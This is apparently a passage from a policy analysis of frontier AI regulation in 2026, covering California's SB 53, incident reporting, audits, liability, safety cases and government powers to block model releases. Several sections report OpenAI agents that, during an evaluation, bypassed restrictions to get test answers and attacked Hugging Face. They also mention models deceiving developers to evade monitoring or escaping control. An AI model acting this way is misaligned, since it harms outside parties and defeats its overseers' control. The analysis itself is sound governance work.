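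These promises address many of the governance gaps that Stelling and colleagues had found, and a company can keep them without a reliable test of whether a model is safe. However, each company chooses its own auditor, and the signatories have yet to develop standards, which they are to do at later meetings, so early audits may have few standards to check against. The accord is not legally enforceable (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*). Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. The accord leaves open whether its measures will become law, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (4 December 2026) found no clear consensus in Congress on what a federal law should contain.

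### Whether this was licensing

The Cato Institute calls the federal process "a licensing system in disguise". It argues that companies could not know what would make a model too dangerous or safe enough to release. The government gave no public reasons for restricting Fable 5, and Anthropic had to negotiate privately to get the model back. Cato opposes FDA-style approval regulation, but considers the improvised federal process worse in some ways, because a statutory regulator would have to explain its decisions and allow appeals. It wants Congress to pass a law with clear limits.

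Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also describes the framework as a "de facto licensing regime". Anthropic wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, but it agrees with Cato that a statute should govern how officials use that power. Supporters and opponents of that power can therefore object to the same decision for similar reasons.

The government can reply that licensing requires permission for every release, whereas it restricted two models after a specific warning and lifted the controls within three weeks. The June order does not require anyone to submit a model. National security officials may also have to act before they can publish their evidence. This defence is stronger for the first few days than for the whole episode. Once officials had made access to Fable 5 conditional on their permission and announced that they had worked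 to "approve" it, the model was in much the same position as a product awaiting a licence. Ghaffary and Eastland also point out that it is unclear whether export controls can lawfully regulate access to an AI model at all.

Anthropic had not refused voluntary testing. It says that the US government, UK AISI and others spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. The episode therefore does not support Cato's claim that companies refusing the supposedly voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. It does show that cooperation did not protect a company from a sudden restriction, which could discourage other developers from volunteering.

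### Voluntary in form, coercive in effect

A scheme is voluntary in form if no law requires a company to take part, but whether it is voluntary in practice depends on what happens to a company that refuses. Suppose officials invite Alder, the imaginary developer, to submit its model for a 30-day review. If Alder can decline with nothing worse than bad publicity, it has a real choice. But if it believes officials might respond to a refusal by finding a reason to restrict the model, it will probably accept, even if nobody has made a threat.

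Companies took part in the federal framework to stay in the government's "good graces", according to a source in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Soon after the June order, the law firm Ropes & Gray warned that voluntary frameworks with broad participation tend to become the expected standard for companies. Some of this pressure is useful, since a scheme that companies could ignore without consequence would achieve little. The danger is that officials can apply it without saying what a company must do to satisfy them.

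Unclear tests make that danger worse. Officials could have judged Fable 5 by at least three reasonable rules, which lead to different conclusions from the same evidence.

| Possible rule for restricting a model | Result for Fable 5 in June 2026 | Difficulty with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has found any way round its safeguards | Restrict | Probably every model on sale would fail |
| A jailbreak unlocks abilities that rival models lack | Allow, on Anthropic's evidence | Officials have to test the rivals too |
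| One jailbreak unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities | Allow, since testers had found none | A model passes until somebody finds one |

Without a published rule, officials can apply whichever standard supports the decision they prefer, and a company cannot show that officials treated a rival more gently. Anthropic admits that governments have no agreed standard for when a jailbreak should make them act. It has begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale that scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. Such a scale could make decisions more consistent even while the scores are rough. Someone would still have to decide what score justifies withdrawing a model, and the companies drafting the scale have a commercial interest in where that threshold is set.

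## Binding duties that do not need a reliable safety test

Officials must decide how serious a jailbreak has to be before they can restrict a model over it, but they can require developers to guard their model weights, and fine them for lying about their tests, without settling that question. The frontier AI laws of three American states and the European Union consist mainly of duties like these.

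### Making companies manage their own risks

Such laws draw on the theory of management-based regulation, which requires companies to plan for their own risks and follow the plan. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer set out the theory in 2003. A regulator can prescribe a method if firms are much alike and it knows which method is best, or set a performance standard if it can easily measure results. Neither approach works well when firms differ and results are hard to measure. Coglianese and Lazer argue that the regulator should then make firms do the planning, because a firm knows its own processes better than any official and can find risks that a general rule would miss.

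Inspectors cannot test every sausage for bacteria, so American food safety rules require meat plants to identify the steps where contamination could occur, set a limit for each step (such as a cooking temperature) and keep records that inspectors can read.

Coglianese and Colton Crum apply the theory to AI in *Leashes, Not Guardrails*. They think AI is too varied and changes too quickly for fixed barriers. A leash lets a dog explore but protects passers-by only if someone holds it. Similarly, a company can choose its own methods, provided that people inside and outside the company keep supervising them.

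Frontier AI fits one of the theory's conditions very well, since nobody can measure catastrophic risk reliably, let alone cheaply. It fits the other less well, because a handful of large companies build similar models in similar ways. But officials don't know the best method either, so they could not prescribe one.

The weakness of this approach is that firms may write plans they don't follow. Coglianese and Lazer accept that firms plan seriously only as far as their own interests overlap with the public goal or inspectors push them. A sausage maker has a business reason to prevent food poisoning, because it would lose customers. An AI developer would suffer only part of the harm from a pandemic it helped cause, so it needs more outside pressure to plan seriously.

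There is some evidence that planning duties can work. Lori Bennear (2007) found that American factories under state laws requiring pollution-prevention plans cut their toxic releases more than other factories did. She could check this because factories report their releases in pounds. But nobody has a similar count for catastrophic AI risk, so a useless plan could go unnoticed for years.

### Publishing a safety framework and following it

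California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is the leading American example. It covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts heavier duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from one incident. The framework must describe how the developer sets danger thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and manages risks from models it uses only internally. The developer must follow this framework and, when it releases a new model, publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results.

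Officials can enforce all this without knowing whether a model is safe, because they compare the company's conduct with its own promises. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, SB 53 prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. Much of the law codifies what major companies already claim to do, according to Brookings, but the legal consequences are new. SB 53 did not yet exist when xAI broke its promise to share evaluation results in 2025, whereas a large developer that fails to follow its framework today risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

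That is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to face it. The law also gives companies a reason to write vague promises, because precise ones are easier to break. A company may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The Act would not stop a developer from withdrawing a pledge to pause, as Anthropic did with its own policy in February 2026.

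The first public dispute over compliance came that month, when a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released its model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this, and Nolan (2026) reports that the company considered the relevant language in its framework ambiguous. If a company can write an ambiguous rule and then choose the reading that suits it, the duty to follow that rule barely constrains it. A court might not accept that defence, but only the state's attorney general can bring the case.

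The law professor Peter Salib defends loose duties of this sort in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand* (2025). He argues that broad legal terms have advantages when nobody yet knows the best precautions, and that they let companies choose the measures that harm innovation least. He adds that complaints about vague wording and overstretched officials would apply to almost any law. His argument is persuasive for the bills he was discussing, California's earlier SB 1047 and the version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025. Both required companies to act reasonably as well as to publish a plan, so a court could have found a weak plan unlawful. SB 53 does not require companies to act reasonably, so it is easier to satisfy with a weak plan.

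New York moved closer to California's approach. Its governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says the March 2026 amendment brings the Act "neatly into alignment" with SB 53. The Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. Salib had predicted that states would copy a well-drafted law instead of writing incompatible ones, and so far he has been right. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on safety frameworks and also lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Even the free-market American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

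The European Union relies more on testing. Since August 2025, the AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models, separate from its postponed rules for high-risk uses. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training exceeds 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Their developers must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to define levels of risk in advance and to decide before release whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

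The developer still chooses the levels, but the European regulator can ask whether the developer's tests were as good as the field allows. That standard is lower while the science is immature, but it still applies. A company that skips a test all its rivals run has plainly failed to meet it.

### Reporting incidents

Incident reporting seems to need even less from evaluators, because the harmful event has already happened. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. If people are in imminent danger, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. New York allows 72 hours for ordinary reports.

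The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was the first serious test of this duty, but California's law did not apply. An official from the state's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The public learned about the attack from Hugging Face, OpenAI and investigators to whom OpenAI had given access.

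The problem is the definition of an incident. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that California, New York and Illinois use the same four categories. Three require actual harm, at minimum a bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

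Arnold and Llerena find each of these elements uncertain in the Hugging Face case. The agents bypassed restrictions to obtain answers to a test, which may or may not count as deceiving OpenAI. They did so during an evaluation, though not one meant to provoke an attack on a real company. The last element is the hardest to satisfy because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage, far short of a disaster that kills 50 people.

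The legislators had therefore made the duty to report depend unnecessarily on judging how much an event raises the risk of catastrophe, which nobody can do reliably. Arnold and Llerena object that reports are supposed to produce the information needed for such judgements. They would base the duty on things that are easier to recognise, such as an unexpected event, a sign of advanced ability in biology or hacking, or a security failure, and let agencies adjust the list as they learn.

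A broader duty would produce more reports, many of them trivial. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident" at an AI company reportable. But the present reports take little effort to write, since the form requires only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description and whether internal use was involved. Arnold and Llerena suggest more relaxed deadlines for less urgent events, and anonymised reports that each cover several of them. OpenAI also wants the law extended, and in August it asked California to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another company's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

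SB 53 separately requires large developers to send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. This could catch problems earlier. Arnold and Llerena warn that a duty triggered by an assessment encourages companies to skip assessments unless the law sets a minimum. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring companies to follow whatever they promise about internal use in their frameworks, but a company that promises little can submit summaries with little in them.

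The public will see few of these documents. Developers submit incident reports and summaries confidentially, through a channel described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. CalMatters (2025) reports that people cannot obtain incident reports through public records requests, and that the copies sent to legislators may omit what companies call trade secrets. The state will publish anonymised annual totals from 2027. Until then outsiders can hardly judge compliance, and legislators may also find it difficult. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

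### Protecting employees who report problems

Employees may know about a broken promise or a suppressed test result long before any official does. SB 53 forbids developers to punish certain employees for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the Act to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague, or to use contracts to prevent them from making such reports. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

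An employee can use this protection without a validated test, but must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. Reporting a breach of the Act is safer, because employees can often prove it from documents. A precise safety framework therefore protects employees better than a vague one, because it gives them clearer breaches to report.

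The main gap is that the Act protects only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An engineer on a product team who comes across evidence of danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking and so is little help if the company has done something dangerous but legal.

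### Securing model weights

If thieves copy a model's weights, the developer's filters and account checks can no longer restrict how the model is used. A duty to guard weights reduces this danger whatever tests have found in the model. Inspectors can check compliance with methods long used in other industries, such as hiring specialists to try to break in. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) sets out five security levels based on the attackers each should withstand, from amateurs to the most capable states. A legislator could pick a level without waiting for better AI evaluations, although it would help to know how dangerous a model is before spending heavily on the highest one.

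SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it secures unreleased weights and to do what it has described, but it doesn't set a level of security. Its incident rules are weaker still, because the theft of a frontier model counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury. The thief might have had the weights for months before anyone could show such harm. Signatories to the European code plan against at least outside criminals and disloyal employees, and they report serious security breaches, including the theft of weights, within five days.

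Even excellent protection of weights does nothing about models whose weights developers publish, and it may not stop a model from misusing access that the developer gave it. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face from inside OpenAI's own test environment, without anyone having stolen their weights.

### What an independent audit can establish

Frameworks, reports and security plans all depend on companies telling the truth. Illinois will check this by requiring independent audits of AI developers' safety practices, and it is the only American jurisdiction to do so, according to Dunne (2026) in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*. KPMG describes the audits as annual compliance audits for large frontier developers, and they begin in 2028.

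A compliance audit answers a narrower question than many people assume. Suppose Alder, the imaginary developer, has a policy under which two outside specialists must attack its filters before each release and a safety committee must review what they find. An auditor might be asked for any of these conclusions:

| Conclusion | Evidence the auditor needs | Does it need a reliable safety test? |
|---|---|---|
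| Alder followed its policy | Contracts, dated test records, committee minutes, interviews | No |
| Alder reported its results honestly | Raw results to compare with the published summary | No |
| Alder's tests were good enough to support its claims | Expert review, and access to rerun the tests | In part |
| Alder's model is acceptably safe | A valid measure of the danger and an agreed pass mark | Yes |

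The first two conclusions resemble those of financial auditing, where an accountant can establish that a company's books are accurate without knowing whether its business will succeed. An auditor who reaches only the first conclusion should not let Alder advertise its model as "independently audited for safety".

The most detailed proposal for AI audits comes from Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want auditors to examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and the way it makes safety decisions. To show how far people can trust an audit, they define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

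- At AAL-1, which matches the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly judge only a particular system.
- At AAL-2, they see more confidential information, depend less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company.
- At AAL-3, they take still less for granted and look at a wider range of systems and processes.
- At AAL-4, they can rule out significant deception by the company.

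Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, but say that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. The levels measure confidence in the audit, not the safety of the model, so an AAL-4 audit could establish beyond doubt that a company was reckless.

One objection is that audits certify little if the law sets no substantive standard. An Illinois auditor could truthfully report that a developer had complied with a framework that required almost nothing. The developer might then gain unearned public trust, while a competitor with a demanding framework received a worse report for missing one step. Brundage and colleagues themselves worry that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise".

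Honesty matters even without a standard, because a later safety standard based on companies' accounts of their own tests will be useless if the public cannot trust those accounts. Brundage and colleagues would also have auditors compare a company with the industry's best practices and choose some of the measures themselves, so that they would still criticise a weak framework. Audits could also show legislators which steps are practical enough to require of everyone. California may be moving in that direction. Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, reports that in November the state recommended legislation with safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers.

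The reply is a good defence of auditing, but only if legislators and companies describe the results accurately. Audits against a company's own policy can catch lies and broken promises, but they can't catch a weak policy that the company follows.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows what a legal right to audit could add. OpenAI invited the research groups METR and Redwood Research to investigate, and their report revealed a great deal about how the agents had behaved. But Mission Local found that the groups had agreed to examine only 18 days, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. An auditor can use emails and logs to find out what a company knew and what it did next, without testing the model. OpenAI could exclude these questions from the investigation because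 nobody had a legal right to ask them.

A company that pays its auditor has influence over it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before taking jobs with companies they have audited. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation, modelled on the body that supervises the accountants of American public companies. Two California bills also address oversight of auditors. AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would make AI auditors enrol with a state agency and let people report their misconduct. SB 813, in its early form, would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. That protection would be hard to justify while certifiers cannot tell whether a model is safe, because it could deny compensation to people injured by a model that had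 wrongly passed.

Annual audits also suit the slow-changing parts of a company better than its models. A board committee may work in much the same way for a year, but developers often change a model within weeks. Brundage and colleagues propose letting a finding lapse automatically when the facts behind it change, and monitoring fast-changing systems continuously. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have made audits compulsory, and SB 53 left that requirement out. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, predicted in February 2026 that audits could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

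### Liability after harm

A government could also leave precautions entirely to developers and make them pay for the damage they cause. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four conditions that determine whether liability works better than regulation in advance.

Liability is a better choice than regulation if companies know more than officials about the risks and precautions, because it gives companies a reason to use that knowledge. It is also cheaper to run, since courts deal only with cases where somebody alleges harm, while regulators have to supervise everyone. But liability deters too little if the harm could exceed what a company can pay, or if victims are unlikely to sue successfully.

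The answers are mixed for frontier AI. Developers know more than officials, but less than they would like because tests are immature. A company can often pay for the damage from fraud or a faulty medical answer, and someone can often trace that damage to a model, but both are unlikely for a pandemic.

Limited assets can greatly weaken a developer's incentive to take precautions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer is worth $20 billion and has a 1% chance each year of causing $200 billion of damage. Precautions that removed the risk would save society $2 billion a year on average. But the company cannot lose more than it has, so the precautions save it at most $200 million a year. If they cost $500 million a year, the company will do without them. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, but insurers need some way to estimate the risk, and weak tests make that difficult.

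To decide a negligence case, courts also need some knowledge of what careful developers do. The injured person usually has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, which is difficult if experts disagree about which tests and safeguards are reasonable. Strict liability, under which a company pays for harm regardless of how careful it was, avoids that question, but the victim still has to prove that the model caused the harm.

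SB 53 gives injured people no new right to compensation, but it leaves duties under other laws in place. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that legislators traded away liability provisions and weakened the bill after lobbying by technology companies. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, claiming that poor safeguards had led to the Hugging Face attack (LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026)). The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges at least 80 other cyber incidents involving OpenAI's agents (Grande (2026), *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing*).

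No court has yet decided whether these claims are true. But the case may reveal facts that the reporting duty and the voluntary investigation did not, because each side in an American lawsuit can usually demand relevant documents from the other. The state can use earlier warnings, such as the irregular activity that OpenAI noticed in May, to argue that an attack was foreseeable. That argument doesn't require a valid score for catastrophic risk.

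Shavell concluded that regulation and liability often work best together. Requiring AI companies to assess risks and keep the results would counter their reluctance to write down doubts that could be used against them in court. It would also give courts better evidence if something went wrong.

### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Most of these duties fall naturally on companies, but legislators have to say which ones. Many have set a threshold based on the computing power used to train a model, which Ball and Ramakrishnan think is a mistake. OpenAI's small model o1-mini outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and programming, yet almost certainly fell below the threshold in SB 1047. Models can also improve when given more time to work on a question, which adds nothing to the training total. That total is also hard to define, because legislators have to decide, for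 example, whether it includes failed training runs or the computing power used to produce artificial training data.

A law that instead applied to models with dangerous abilities would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a trigger such as a company spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They compare frontier AI with banking, where a failure in a company's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a medicine usually stays as safe as it was when it left the factory.

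Regulating the company rather than individual models makes several duties easier to write. SB 53 requires a transparency report for each new or "substantially modified" model, and the developer decides what counts as substantial. A law aimed at the company could avoid that judgement by requiring the developer to disclose, at regular intervals, any major new ability or dangerous tendency in any of its systems. It could also cover risks that don't come from any single model, such as a disloyal employee, the theft of a valuable training method, or many small models working together.

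SB 53's duties mostly concern how the company behaves, but they apply only to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model above the computing threshold. The framework has to cover only models of that size, so a large developer's small but capable model can fall outside it. Because the duty to publish a framework also depends on revenue, a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but few customers would be exempt. A test based on spending would cover it. From 2027 a state department must recommend each year whether to update these definitions.

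Companies might try to avoid a spending threshold by splitting into smaller firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking and labour law already treat closely connected firms as one, and that evasion would be easy to spot among so few developers. They are less confident about what should happen if dangerous abilities spread to many companies behind the frontier. Strict controls on who may possess or use such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without other countries' cooperation. They therefore place more emphasis on making critical infrastructure harder to attack, and admit they have no very good answer to the rest of the problem.

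## Proposals to let government stop a release

California's SB 53 lets the state fine a large developer that breaks its own safety framework, but it gives no official the power to stop a release. Several proposals from 2026 would give the federal government that power or something close to it. Most of their supporters accept that safety tests are immature, so they have had to work out what else officials could rely on.

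### The proposals of 2023 and OpenAI's changes of position

In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting requirements to show officials what developers were doing, and a means of enforcement, which might include a licence to release a model. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, outlined a law under which an independent body would license developers of advanced general-purpose models. None of these proposals included a test that could tell safe models from dangerous ones, and Congress passed no licensing law.

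OpenAI then moved away from licensing. In 2024 it opposed California's SB 1047, arguing that such rules were a federal matter, and in May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. The company partly reversed its position in June 2026. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* would make government testing compulsory but let the developer decide whether to release the model.

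By September, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI was urgently asking for legislation. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, called for mandatory national rules based on what models can do. He wrote that OpenAI expected to support bills that materially raised safety standards, even if it would have designed them differently. He also endorsed four California bills, including the two on AI auditors and assessors. OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them, and he attributed the change to the recent jump in capabilities. He wants governments to agree on when AI development should slow or stop, but the plan he recommends to Congress is still the June blueprint, which would not give government a veto.

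### Making the developer argue its case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. British regulators have required one for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s. The operator writes the argument, and the regulator decides whether it is sound. The evidence can include test results, but the decision doesn't depend on any single score, so the method appeals to people who want strict rules before good tests exist.

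The most direct application to weak AI tests is *Declare and Justify*, by Barnett and Thiergart (2024). They point out that a developer who concludes from a test that its model is harmless relies on several assumptions, often without stating them. They propose requiring developers to publish these assumptions and defend them to outside experts. The table shows their view of three assumptions behind any claim that an existing model lacks a dangerous ability.

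| Assumption | If the danger is people misusing the model | If the danger is the model acting on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators have considered every route to harm | Perhaps justifiable, but difficult for attackers backed by a state | Much harder, since a model may notice routes that people miss |
| A model that fails the substitute task cannot do the dangerous one | Perhaps justifiable, if evaluators know the threat as well as attackers do | Unclear how anyone could justify it |
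| Evaluators brought out the model's full ability | Perhaps justifiable, if they test a version without safety training and the public gets only monitored access | Unclear how anyone could justify it |

Claims about future models need seven more assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators could track what goes into a model, such as computing power and data, if developers reported it honestly. But they don't think anyone can yet justify assuming that a warning sign will appear well before the danger does, and no evaluator has a record of accurate forecasts.

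Their proposed rule would stop development, and some releases, if tests reveal too much danger or if the developer cannot show that its assumptions hold "with very high probability".

Suppose a law of this kind applies to Alder, the imaginary developer whose model seems to give beginners some help with a dangerous virus. In its first safety case, Alder claims that the model cannot help a beginner enough to matter, because the model scored just below the company's threshold on a written virology test. The reviewers ask whether the model could give useful advice based on a photograph of a failed cell culture. Alder never tested this. The reviewers also ask whether Alder tested a version without refusal training. Alder did not, so the model may have declined to answer questions that it could have answered. The reviewers reject the safety case, although nobody has shown that the model is dangerous.

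Alder returns with a narrower claim, conceding that the model might help but arguing that very few people could get that help. It will offer the model only to 200 research institutions whose identities it has checked, keep the weights on secured computers, and watch accounts for work on dangerous viruses. The case now depends on impostors failing the identity checks, thieves being unable to reach the weights, and staff responding to alarms in time. Alder has paid specialists to pose as a research institute, try to break into its network and send forbidden requests, and it reports how often they succeeded and what it fixed afterwards. The reviewers could accept this case for a year, with their acceptance lapsing if Alder publishes the weights or opens the model to everyone.

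The narrower case is easier to judge because it depends less on measuring what the model can do. It still depends on tests, and a failed break-in does not prove that a better thief would fail too, but security specialists have much more experience with such tests. It would not help much against a model that might pursue its own aims, because such a model could look for ways round the controls itself.

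### Whether officials could judge the argument

The developer knows far more about its model than any reviewer does, and it can submit hundreds of pages that are hard to check. An official with a few weeks and a small staff may end up judging how thorough the submission looks.

Safety cases have failed before. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people, although contractors had recently completed a safety case for it. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) found that the people involved had treated the exercise largely as paperwork and had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. A frontier model is much harder to understand than that aircraft, which engineers understood well.

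A list of assumptions gives reviewers some protection against this, because they can concentrate on the few claims that would invalidate the argument if false, rather than repeat every test. Barnett and Thiergart also propose publishing the assumptions where this is safe, so that people outside the company and the government could find mistakes.

However, if many assumptions cannot be justified today and the law stops developers who cannot justify them, honest reviewers would have to stop a good deal of frontier development, which some supporters of safety cases may not want. Barnett and Thiergart accept this, and their position is coherent if the possible harm is thought to be large enough. Officials who wanted to avoid that result would probably lower the required probability, and the rule doesn't specify how far. "Very high probability" could mean 95% or 99.99%, and nobody can measure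 the probability of these assumptions to either standard.

### Testing without a veto

The 2026 proposals mostly avoid asking officials to certify that a model is safe, and OpenAI's blueprint goes furthest in avoiding this. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, would first get permanent legal status, more money and better access to classified computers. Once it had enough experts and equipment, the most capable models would need a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI would examine each model's abilities and safeguards and recommend changes. The developer would then decide what to do, publish the findings and explain its response.

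The blueprint therefore gives immature tests little legal force. A false alarm causes the developer some embarrassment and may drive away customers, but it cannot block a harmless model. The weakness is that a developer could also publish a correct warning about a dangerous model, add a confident reply, and release the model the same day.

### Blocking a release over a bad evaluation

Anthropic's framework of June 2026 sets out a range of blocking powers without choosing between them. One option is for a government agency to review the developer's reports and those of an independent evaluator. The agency could act on any of four grounds:

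- The developer has not completed or published the required reports or evaluation.
- The evaluator was not qualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the job properly.
- The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

Only the last of these depends on a finding about danger. If Alder gave its evaluator only three days with the filtered version of the model, officials could object to those limits without forming a view about viruses. They could then seek a fine, or a ban on further releases until Alder fixed the problem. In extreme cases they could restrict a model already in use.

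Anthropic also suggests limits on the agency, which legislators could combine. One would require the agency to ask a court for any remedy, and another would bar it from acting on its own assessment of risk. The second limit would prevent officials from blocking a model out of general unease. But if Alder's evaluator had plenty of time and still wrongly concluded that the model was safe, officials who knew better could do nothing. This limit therefore reduces false blocks but makes some false clearances impossible to correct.

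Much then depends on who chooses the evaluator. Anthropic recognises that companies may seek out the least demanding evaluator, and proposes that officials rate evaluators and perhaps assign the best ones to developers at random. In June it did not claim that there were enough good evaluators.

### Blocking a release over imminent danger

In October Anthropic showed lawmakers a draft bill that would grant a much narrower power. According to Reuters, citing Politico, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. An evaluator who found such a risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge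 in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model, and no other part of the government could suspend it.

As reported, the draft drops the procedural grounds for blocking a release. A developer that gave its evaluator three days to test a model might still face a penalty, but to stop the release the government would have to prove to a judge that the model is dangerous. That proof would depend heavily on immature tests, and because the burden is on the government, the release would usually go ahead when the evidence is weak.

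The FRONTIER Act has a similar trigger but lets an official act first. Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026) announced the bill on 23 July. Obernolte is a Republican from California, and his co-author, Lori Trahan, is a Democrat from Massachusetts. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives the text, under which the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The procedure has several steps:

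1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to disclose the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it.
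3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order, which lasts up to 90 days.
4. The developer can challenge the final order in court. The Secretary can renew it only with a new finding based on current facts.

Under the bill, the Secretary must apply a technical assessment before making a finding only if the department has already published relevant methods. A provisional order never requires a technical assessment. Without published methods, the Secretary can rely on other evidence, such as a theft of weights or an agent's attack on another company. Testing can therefore play a larger role as the methods improve, but a Secretary who wants more discretion would have a reason not to publish methods.

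The procedure would have given Anthropic more protection in June 2026, when the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 by private letter. The department would have had to describe the danger, state what would end the restriction and notify Congress within three days. But the courts could not have reviewed a provisional order unless Anthropic raised a constitutional claim. The Fable 5 restrictions lasted only 18 days, so they could have ended before a judge considered the evidence.

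The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would prevent some improvised controls, but perhaps not all, because an official could claim to be acting on different grounds, such as a smaller or less immediate threat to national security.

Orders would normally also cover modified versions of a model and new models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not escape an order by retraining the model slightly. This addresses part of Carpenter and Ezell's worry that regulators cannot identify a product that keeps changing.

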